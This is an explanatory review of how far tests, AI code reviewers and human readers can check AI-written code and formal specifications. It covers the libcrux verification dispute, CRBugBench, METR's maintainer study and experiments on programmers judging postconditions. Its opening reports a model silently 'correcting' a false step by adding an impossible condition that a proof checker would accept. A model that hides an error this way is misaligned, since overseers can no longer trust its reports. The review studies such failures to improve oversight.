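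Models sometimes correct a mistake silently when they should report it. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The researchers deliberately supplied a false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the condition can never hold. A statement with an impossible condition is always provable, so a proof checker would have accepted this one. Using a second model as a judge helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in machine-written specifications.

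These results are improving quickly. Ganesh (2026) reports in *AIProver* that 79.8 percent of Claude Code's translations of mathematics kept their meaning when the AIProver system was added, up from 41.9 percent without it.

If a future model inferred the intent correctly 999 times in 1,000, asking a person to approve every specification would be hard to justify for ordinary software. But a company could learn how accurate the model was only by comparing its guesses with what people said they wanted, and it would have to repeat the comparison as the requests changed. Past choices are also little help with a question nobody has settled, such as how much the shop should refund when a customer returns half of a discounted bundle. The model may propose a good policy, but until someone at the shop adopts it, there is no intent for the model to infer.

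### Wishes that change with use

Users often don't know exactly what they want before they use a program, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. Suppose a warehouse manager asks for an alert whenever stock of any item falls below ten. An agent writes the program and proves that it does exactly this. After a week of 400 alerts a day, the manager realises that the alerts matter only for items that sell quickly. The specification matched what the manager wanted at the start, so no check at that point could have found the problem.

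Better questions would catch some of these cases earlier. Burns and colleagues recommend tools that question users to bring out their unstated assumptions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this with examples. It generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the task is to find the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], it might propose [2,2]. A user who had never thought about repeated values can reject that at a glance, and TiCoder then discards the programs that produce it. A user who has no view can answer "undefined".

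But examples only raise questions on which the candidate programs differ. If every candidate sends an alert for every item, TiCoder has no basis for prompting the manager about slow sellers.

This weakens the second view more than it weakens the claim that a person is necessary. Approval of a specification can't be final before anyone has used the software, and for some products it may be better to release a rough version to a few people first. Those users then supply the missing judgement, perhaps without being asked. For example, a system could detect that the manager dismisses most alerts unread and propose a change. But the manager may still want the alerts and lack the time to read them, so this evidence also needs interpretation. Learning from use is also a poor way to specify a program whose first failure would be very damaging.

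### Errors in an approved specification

The experts who called the common-elements specification strong were wrong, so a person's approval does not guarantee that a specification is strong. Specifications in cryptography are unusually precise, but a dispute still arose in February 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen.

The critic was Nadim Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software (2026), which sells security audits and released a competitor to another Cryspen library three months after its criticism. On 5 February it published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied on 12 February, and Symbolic Software answered the same day.

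Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He said the team had proved only parts of libcrux correct, and that the code repository recorded which parts and which properties. Users also had to trust the compilers, the verification tools and some hand-written connecting code. In his experience, bugs kept turning up in such unverified components, while large verified ones stayed free of them. The library's documentation, Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4*, described it as a pre-release version and asked people to contact the maintainers before using it in production.

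HACL* is an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan also acknowledged that in its nine years of use, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications they were proving the code against. Each time, they had to change the code and the proofs.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* then reported two errors in the specification for ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that should resist attack by quantum computers. One concerned rounding. ML-KEM compresses some numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand a compressed number *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder. The specification added the wrong number:

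```text
standard:        (3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) ÷ 2^d
specification:   (3329 × x + 1664) ÷ 2^d
```

The figure 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct in the compression formula just above, which divides by 3329. With *d* = 4, a compressed 0 should expand to 0, but under the specification it expands to 104.

The other error was in encryption. The specification added numbers in two different mathematical representations without first converting one of them, which is like adding miles to kilometres. Symbolic Software also found a false step in a proof, according to which numbers between 0 and 4095 each fit in a single bit.

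According to the post, the code that users run did both the rounding and the conversion correctly, so any real attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the specification's errors. But the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, and a status page listed the work as verified.

Bhargavan wrote that every proposed change had to pass verification of all the code before it merged, but Symbolic Software found no automated job that switched on checking for the slow proofs. His article responded to the earlier vulnerabilities, not these findings, so it doesn't explain the difference. If the post describes the settings correctly, the status page's claim that the code had been proved correct does not hold, though Bhargavan's statement about bugs may still be true of the running code, which computed the right numbers.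 Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the matter, but anyone can check its claim about the rounding error by putting zero into the formula.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later counted thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The nine fit Bhargavan's view that bugs occur mostly outside the verified parts. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, though the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed two of the thirteen flaws in March.

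The wrong rounding formula went uncorrected for 18 months, and Symbolic Software reports that Bhargavan, a leading expert, wrote it. Testing that 0 expands to 0 would have caught the error, because a specification that requires 104 rejects the correct output and fails Lahiri's soundness measure. People are evidently poor at noticing when a formula differs from what its author meant, so a machine should check for this wherever it can.

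The machine would still have needed the standard to establish that 0 was right. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues point out in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that such standards are typically written in semi-formal English with formulas and pseudocode, so someone has to translate them before a verifier can use them. Other tools can find mistakes that a person or a model makes in the translation, but they can't find a wrong goal in the standard in the same way. The user who wanted both 2s removed is the authority on that wish, however badly they might read a postcondition. This is true even without the philosophical position, mentioned by Barr and colleagues, that human judgement is correct by definition.

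### When a person has to act

A person is needed when software takes on a purpose that nobody has yet confirmed, or when two artefacts disagree and no agreed standard can settle it. The person has to see something that would look different if the software were going to do the wrong thing. They don't have to read code, and they don't always have to read a formal specification. For example, rejecting [2,2] as the common elements of two lists establishes that the result shouldn't contain repeats. But "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or keeping none, and approving a summary that fits both readings wouldn't show which one the person wants.

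How early someone should decide what a program must do depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do before someone corrects it. If the program could send money to the wrong account, someone should decide before it runs. A warehouse manager setting up alerts can safely find out what they should do by trying them.

In two verification projects from November 2026, people still had to judge the specification. Language models wrote all the code and proofs in Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, and its developers say that neither needs human review. Models also wrote the specifications, but people reviewed those by hand. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's main protocol library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that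 people have to trust.

Some of those 26,000 lines describe the processor's instructions, and engineers can test these against real chips without asking anyone what Signal should do. Other lines state the protocol's guarantees, for example that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. A prover can establish that the code provides this guarantee, but people had to decide that a messaging app should have it.

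## What tests and AI reviewers catch and miss

People may have to decide what a program should do, but tests and AI reviewers can do much of the checking of whether the code does it. How much checking is left for people depends on which faults these tools miss and how often they reject correct code, because someone has to investigate each false alarm.

### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

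In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study of whether the people who maintain open-source projects would accept AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on its fix. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

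Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR used that figure as a baseline, so a model would score 50 percent if maintainers accepted 34 percent of its changes. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

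Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so its figures describe an earlier generation of models. More recent research has measured code quality by how well agents can build on existing code, with mixed results. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents failed follow-up tasks more often when an agent, rather than a human, had written the earlier code. Standard measures of maintainability did not explain this well. Small, unintended differences in what the code did were the clearest sign of a problem.

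Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found a much smaller difference. When the earlier code had passed hidden tests, each model's success rate on the next request differed by no more than four points between code written by people and code written by the agent. For Opus 5.5, the rates were 96.5 and 95.9 percent. This suggests that undetected mistakes do more harm than poor style, at least to agents. Neither study measured how easily people could work with the code.

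### Tests with faults of their own

A failed test doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. In METR's sample, the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems checked. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Software flagged suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 34.1 percent of the benchmark to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4 percent.

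Some of the tests were too strict. Suppose the request is for a program that refuses impossible dates, and the hidden test accepts only the message "Invalid date". A program that refuses 31 February with the message "No such date" meets the request but fails the test. Other tests checked only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete program could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common flaw for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. In other tasks, the request was misleading or left out something the tests required.

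OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to recognise every acceptable solution. Tests written for that broader purpose seem to do much better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed the results of the DeepSWE benchmark's hand-written tests in 1.4 percent of runs, compared with 32.4 percent for the tests that SWE-Bench Pro inherited.

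A test can also be irrelevant to the change it comes with. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to speed up slow programs. In most of the merged changes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such a test may show that the program still gives the right answers, but it's no evidence that it got faster.

### Mistakes outside the request

Even good tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. In one case, a contributor changed how the testing tool pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copies of its libraries. The new code looked for a standard marker file, and it passed the tests and a human review. But environments made with the popular tool conda didn't contain that file, and 23 days later a user reported that pytest was collecting test files from installed packages.

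In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases in which one change introduced a defect and a later one repaired it. They gave eleven models the original task without mentioning the defect. On average, the models passed the original task's tests in 60.7 percent of cases, but passed them and avoided the defect in only 14.8 percent. The models seldom noticed the defect on their own, but when the researchers described it, they repaired it in an average of 91.2 percent of cases.

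Asking agents to think ahead raised Claude Opus 5's combined score by 11 points, although such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular ready-made instructions for code review did not help. The results don't show that people would do better, because the benchmark contains only defects that human authors and reviewers had let through.

Agents' own tests often miss their mistakes too. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests. Each request started a new conversation and built on the code left by the previous one. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The agents completed 51 percent of the chains on average. This rose to 59 percent when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed and had one chance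 to repair the work.

### How CRBugBench measures review agents

A review agent might catch what the author's tests miss. Companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's count of changes that receive substantive comments, can't show how many bugs get past the reviewer. To measure that, Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks, each containing a bug confirmed by people. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large codebases at one company.

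The researchers found the bugs in the projects' records. Human reviewers had pointed out some of them, and the author of the change had fixed those before the merge. Others were discovered only after the merge. The researchers traced these back from the later fix by looking up which change had last edited the lines it replaced. They used language models to filter out complaints about style and other matters that weren't bugs. They then checked 40 of the remaining bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material available.

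The agent receives the code as it stood at the time, with the proposed change and its title and description. Nobody tells it there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, most serious first, and three language models vote on whether each comment identifies the known bug. The main score is the share of known bugs identified in the first five comments.

On the open-source tasks, that share rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9 percent with Claude Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging. It also caught 64.2 percent of those that people had found only after merging, which had got past whatever human review the projects did. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

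Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on the company's code. One reason is that only 22.8 percent of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference explains a fifth of the drop. Some of the open-source code may also have been in the models' training data, whereas the company's code can't have been.

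The score doesn't account for false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and a developer has to read all of them, including those that match no recorded bug. Some of those may still describe real bugs. Opus 5 was the newest model tested, and stronger ones have come out since July.

### Bugs that review agents miss

Yang and colleagues estimated how several features of a change or a bug each affect the odds that an agent finds the bug, holding the other features constant. The odds are the chance that the agent finds the bug divided by the chance that it doesn't.

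| Feature | Odds of detection multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 |
| The change is itself a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.52 |
| The bug makes the program harder to use, instead of giving wrong results | 0.45 |

Agents may do badly on bug fixes because they focus on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

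The six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on that file in 80.2 percent, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and about 8 percent running code.

Agents also assumed that the comments and code they read were correct. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment and the change's description described what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

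A reviewer can avoid this error by running the code. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and tried the new code on them. It found that the code could extract an identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

### Wrong changes that agents approve

If an AI reviewer can approve a change on its own, its verdict matters more than its comments. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude 5.5 models for verdicts on 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used stronger tests and a later check of the results to classify 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests.

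The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45 percent at its high one. No model accepted a smaller share at any setting. Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes, so its errors were mostly the dangerous kind, accepting wrong code. Stronger tests reject about one in six of the Django changes that pass the original tests. With that mix of correct and wrong changes, Opus at high effort would still raise the share of correct code among accepted changes from 83.3 to 91.2 percent.

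Across all settings, the models together accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those cases their feedback described the fault that made the change wrong. CRBugBench would count such a review as a success because it mentions the bug, but the bug would still ship if nobody read the comment.

Some of the reviewer's apparent errors may have been reasonable decisions, because the tests may have checked for behaviour that the problem report did not require. This possibility also bears on OpenAI's complaint about strict tests. A Claude model later classified the 55 wrong changes by whether the report required the tested behaviour. It classed the behaviour as clearly required in only 6 cases and as not required in 32. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the 6, but 17 of the 32. The classification is uncertain, and 6 cases are too few to show how good the reviewer is. Two of the three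 researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which develops a product that uses AI reviewers in this way.

Two other studies also found errors of judgement, of different kinds. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished work was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested reviewers on code that describes computer hardware and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than anything else the researchers tried. A team therefore can't assume that its AI reviewer is too lenient or too strict, and has to measure both kinds of error on its own code.

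### Reviews of instructions for agents

Many projects now contain files, such as AGENTS.md, that tell coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. The files are ordinary prose, so no compiler or test can show that a rule in them is true or necessary. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 changes that touched such files and found that 71.9 percent received no substantive review of the instructions. Most of these edits were part of a larger change, and reviewers often commented only on the code.

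The researchers then collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised and checked that they were well founded. They gave three review agents 446 of the changes, with the full codebase as it stood at the time, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns the agents also raised. Each agent raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of them, and together the three raised 6.9 percent.

In their ordinary reviews, people and AI looked for different things. A quarter of people's concerns were about something missing from the file, such as a command the agent would need, compared with about 5 percent of the AI reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers wrote more about formatting. In the experiment, the agents raised none of the 38 concerns about things that had never existed in the project. For example, one human reviewer pointed out that a rule mentioned a "public" directory the project didn't have, which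 an agent with access to the files could have checked.

These figures are much lower than CRBugBench's, partly because an agent got credit only for raising the same concern as the human reviewer, not for finding a different real problem. A second human reviewer would probably also have missed many of the first one's concerns, since several categories, such as whether a rule is worth having, are matters of judgement. The models were also older than the best available in November. The paper's title therefore claims too much. But some of the misses mattered, because authors acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three agents missed and whose outcome was recorded.

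### When two reviewers miss the same bug

A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch bugs the first one misses, but this helps less if both tend to miss the same bugs. If each misses 28 percent of bugs, roughly the rate for Opus 5 in CRBugBench, both would miss about 8 percent if their misses were independent, and the full 28 percent if they missed exactly the same ones.

```text
share missed by both = share missed by the first
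                       × share of those that the second also misses
```

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second also misses 28 percent of the bugs that the first missed, so together they miss about 8 percent (0.28 × 0.28). If they miss exactly the same bugs, the pair still misses 28 percent. The table shows the cases between these extremes.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bugs missed by both, out of 1,000 |
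|---|---|
| 28% (independent mistakes) | 78 |
| 50% | 140 |
| 75% | 210 |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 280 |

In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 28 at high effort. If their mistakes were independent, they would have had about 13 accepted changes in common. They actually had 21 in common, so Haiku would have stopped only 5 of the 26 that Opus accepted. Their mistakes may be more alike because both models come from the same company. The overlap may also look larger than it is if some of the 21 changes weren't wrong.

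Reviewing with models from different companies seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that Claude model found 64 of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. The study is small, and only a third of the material was code.

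In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found little benefit from combining reviews by different models. They had an agent combine reviews from three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The combined review found 66.8 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging, compared with 65.6 percent for a single review by one of the OpenAI models, and cost nearly four times as much. Combining three reviews by that same OpenAI model found 68 percent. If the three different models had made independent mistakes, their reviews would together have contained about 96 percent of the bugs. However, the agent may have discarded some correct findings, so bugs that all three models missed may not explain the whole shortfall.

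Other evidence points to substantial overlap in models' errors. Song cites work by Kim and colleagues in which two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models overlapped more. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that five models, mostly small ones, all found nothing in 19 of 150 samples with known bugs. The paper's figures for pairs of models are hard to trust because they show pairs finding fewer bugs than one model in the pair found alone.

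In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten agents failed the same 16 percent of the chains at the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16 percent. If their failures had been independent, each group would have been less than one chain out of 280. Similar training may not be the cause, because some tasks are simply hard. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of generated tests in which models' errors clustered tightly while people's were widely spread, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a team can't count on a second agent to succeed where the first failed.

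Monperrus, who argues for ending human review, acknowledges that a model may miss the kind of security flaw it tends to write. He recommends several reviewers based on different models, all of which must agree before a change ships. However, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 changes to public projects that AI products had written and reviewed, and the same product did both in 208,145 of them. A product can run different models, and people may also have reviewed some of these changes, but few had a reviewer from a different product.

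The bugs that people and agents miss seem to overlap less than the bugs that different agents miss. By design, human reviewers had caught half of CRBugBench's open-source bugs before merging. Opus 5 missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8 percent of those they hadn't, so bugs that were hard for people were also somewhat harder for the agent. Together they would have missed 17.9 percent of the bugs, compared with 14 percent if their mistakes had been independent. This estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet and assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew an agent was checking the same code.

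## How well people judge the code and specifications they are shown

A team may be relying on a person to notice when an AI reviewer misses a bug or a specification states the wrong rule. The view that people should approve specifications depends heavily on readers being able to recognise a wrong one without reading the code. In recent experiments, people were poor at judging formulas and seemed to do better with single results.

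### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge postconditions that language models had written for 26 short functions from HumanEval. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. Each function had one correct postcondition, which accepts every correct output, and one incorrect one, which rejects at least one correct output. In Lahiri's terms, the incorrect postconditions were unsound.

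Each participant saw ten functions, about half of them with an incorrect postcondition. They had to assume that each function worked and decide whether its postcondition described it accurately. They accepted 74 percent of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a team couldn't use it to decide which approvals need a second look. The time they spent was slightly more informative, averaging 123 seconds for those who caught an error and 97 for those who missed one.

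Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards accepting what an AI proposes, or that finding an error may take more effort than confirming a correct statement. The experiment included no human-written postconditions for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. They had designed it to test written explanations and did not expect the gap between 74 and 49 percent. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size varied greatly between functions. For one function that matches parentheses, participants recognised 82 percent of the incorrect postconditions and only 18 percent of the correct ones.

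### An error that nine in ten missed

The largest gap in the other direction was for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. With the names changed, the incorrect postcondition was:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

This line goes through list *a* and keeps each number that is also in *b* and occurs exactly once in the result. It then sorts the numbers it kept and requires the result to equal that sorted list.

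If *a* = [1,1,2] and *b* = [1,4], the right result is [1]. The line keeps both 1s from *a*, because 1 is in *b* and occurs once in [1]. It then compares [1] with [1,1] and rejects the right result. For these lists, it would accept only an empty result.

Ten percent of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised it as wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The error is hard to see because `result.count(x) == 1` looks like the rule against repeats in the function's description. But it counts repeats in the result, and the repeats that cause the problem are in *a*. Both examples in the description also pass, since neither has a repeat in its first list. One has a repeated 5 in its second list, which may make the examples seem to cover repeats.

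The correct version requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but it doesn't require the result to include every number the lists share, so an empty list always satisfies it. Expert reviewers had overlooked the same omission in the specification that Lahiri discusses. Kaufman and colleagues counted this version as correct because it never rejects a right answer, and they asked participants separately how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, these completeness ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each postcondition could catch.

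Ten other programmers then thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. Many compared the postcondition clause by clause with the function, which works well when a clause is missing. One participant quickly noticed that a postcondition did not check that the inputs were integers. The method works less well for the common-elements function, where every clause seems to have a counterpart in the description.

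Trying a list with a repeated item would expose that error, but participants mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgements.

### Explanations that raised confidence

Kaufman and colleagues had expected plain-English comments to help. They tested each postcondition with no comment and with four kinds of comment. The examples in the table describe the correct postcondition for the common-elements function. The times are averages across all functions, adjusted for differences between participants and between items.

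| Comment | Example | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94 seconds |
| Exact | Every element of the result is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats | 115 seconds |
| Too loose | The same, but without the rule against repeats | 112 seconds |
| Too strict | The same, but each element must also occur exactly once in both lists | 110 seconds |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | 105 seconds |

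Even with exact comments, participants were not significantly more accurate than with no comments. Loose comments made them less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than they were with no comments (an average of 4.25 versus 3.99). Accuracy was 54 percent with loose comments and 63 percent with none, but the difference might be due to chance. Readers may find a loose sentence easy to agree with because it contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

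This is a problem for teams that hope to make formal specifications readable by adding a summary. A model may write both the specification and the summary, and a reader who approves an incomplete summary may wrongly believe they have checked the specification itself.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 10 of 100 specifications are wrong, and a team uses only those that a reviewer accepts. If the reviewer does as well as the participants did, the result is:

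```text
right ones accepted:             90 × 0.74 ≈ 67
wrong ones accepted:             10 × 0.51 ≈ 5
share of accepted ones wrong:    5 ÷ 72 ≈ 7%
```

The share of wrong specifications falls only from 10 percent before review to about 7 percent among those the reviewer accepts. The reviewer also rejects 28 specifications, 23 of which were right, and someone has to investigate them all. If two reviewers both had to accept each specification and their mistakes were independent, the share would fall to 5 percent, but they would reject almost half of the right ones. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since nearly everyone missed the error in the common-elements function.

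The calculation applies one experiment's results to a very different setting. The functions were small, and the participants were judging someone else's request. Someone approving a specification for their own software knows better what they want, although a real specification may be much longer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues expect the results to hold for newer models because they concern human understanding. That is plausible, but the mistakes newer models still make could be easier or harder to spot.

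The participants also missed errors that software can find. Enough good tests will expose an unsound postcondition, and the automated measures that Lahiri recommends use tests in this way. If a team runs those tests first, people will mostly face other errors, such as a missing requirement or a misread request. The experiment doesn't measure how often people would catch a misread request, because every participant had the right function to compare with.

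### Asking about one result at a time

TiCoder, the system that asks users whether particular outputs are right, gives people something easier to judge. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it chooses its questions. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and gives each test a score:

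```text
score = smaller group ÷ larger group
(the groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it)
```

The best test divides the programs evenly, because either answer then removes half of them. A test that every program passes scores zero. Suppose the user wants a program that recognises two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". If some programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and others don't, TiCoder might have the user say whether it should count too.

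Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea with 15 programmers. Lahiri, a co-author, later called them professional developers, but nine came from academia. Each participant did three small tasks, each of which required finding the one right program among five. They did one task without help. In another, they first accepted or rejected two proposed outputs, and in the third they supplied two outputs themselves. The tool then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

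| What participants did before choosing a program | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two proposed outputs | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent is statistically significant, and so is the fall in mental load with either kind of question. The rise to 64 percent isn't significant, nor are the differences in time.

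Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to read. Correct answers left three or four programs instead of five, so a random choice would have been right 25 to 33 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. The remaining programs were also quicker to compare, and participants could use the tests to check them. The study therefore shows that the whole procedure helped, but not how much the form of the question contributed.

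One task more directly compares judging an output with supplying one. Participants needed a program that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, the tool wrongly proposed that "Hello_world" should count as two runs of lowercase letters, and everyone rejected this. Only about five people answered each version of a question, so these results are suggestive at best.

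If a user answers a question wrongly, the tool discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users must be able to skip questions. They also simulated a user who never made a mistake. On one set of problems, a single yes-or-no answer from this simulated user raised the accuracy of GPT-4's top suggestion from 67 to 82 percent, but real users would gain less.

### Whether the question matters more than the reviewer

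Among the 86 programmers, years of experience did not predict accuracy, nor did skill in Python or practice in writing assertions. The kind of postcondition did seem to matter. The odds of judging one correctly were about twice as high when it checked a value's type or compared two quantities, though Kaufman and colleagues looked for such patterns only after seeing the data. In the TiCoder study, the same participants did much better after answering questions about outputs. So the form of the question may well matter more than the reviewer's experience.

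A reviewer's method also affects accuracy. One participant in the TiCoder study traced every program by hand, ran tests to check each suspected bug, and got all three tasks right. Some who failed had tested only the programs that looked promising. Careful checking may partly make up for a badly chosen question, though it takes more time.

Neither study gave people the same specification both as a formula and as an example. The common-elements function would suit such a test. Instead of the faulty line, a tool could show people the inputs [1,1,2] and [1,4] with an empty list as the proposed output. Almost anyone who understood the task would reject that output, which would expose the error. But the example works only because the first list contains a repeat. For [1,2] and [1,4], the faulty line accepts the right answer, [1].

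A formula also covers inputs that nobody has thought to ask about. People could therefore judge examples while software checks the formula against their answers, so that nobody would have to find a misplaced count by reading the formula.

### Reviewing code with an AI's comments at hand

People reviewing code now often start from an AI's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects human reviews in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, a controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted faults in the programs. Most of these made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

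Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from GPT-4's comments in another third. In the rest, they started from comments that named every planted fault. The researchers had written these comments but presented them as an AI's work.

Developers with GPT-4's comments found a median of 50 percent of the planted faults, the same as developers working alone. GPT-4 had already named 42 percent on average, so the developers added little. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those working alone, though that difference isn't statistically significant.

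The likely reason is that the comments directed their attention. Developers who started from GPT-4's comments mostly stayed with the lines it had flagged. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone.

GPT-4's result is out of date, because AI reviewers such as Claude Opus 5 now catch most of the known bugs in CRBugBench's open-source tasks. A developer who started from such a review would probably find more bugs than a developer working alone. The experiment's third condition supports this, because developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted fault.

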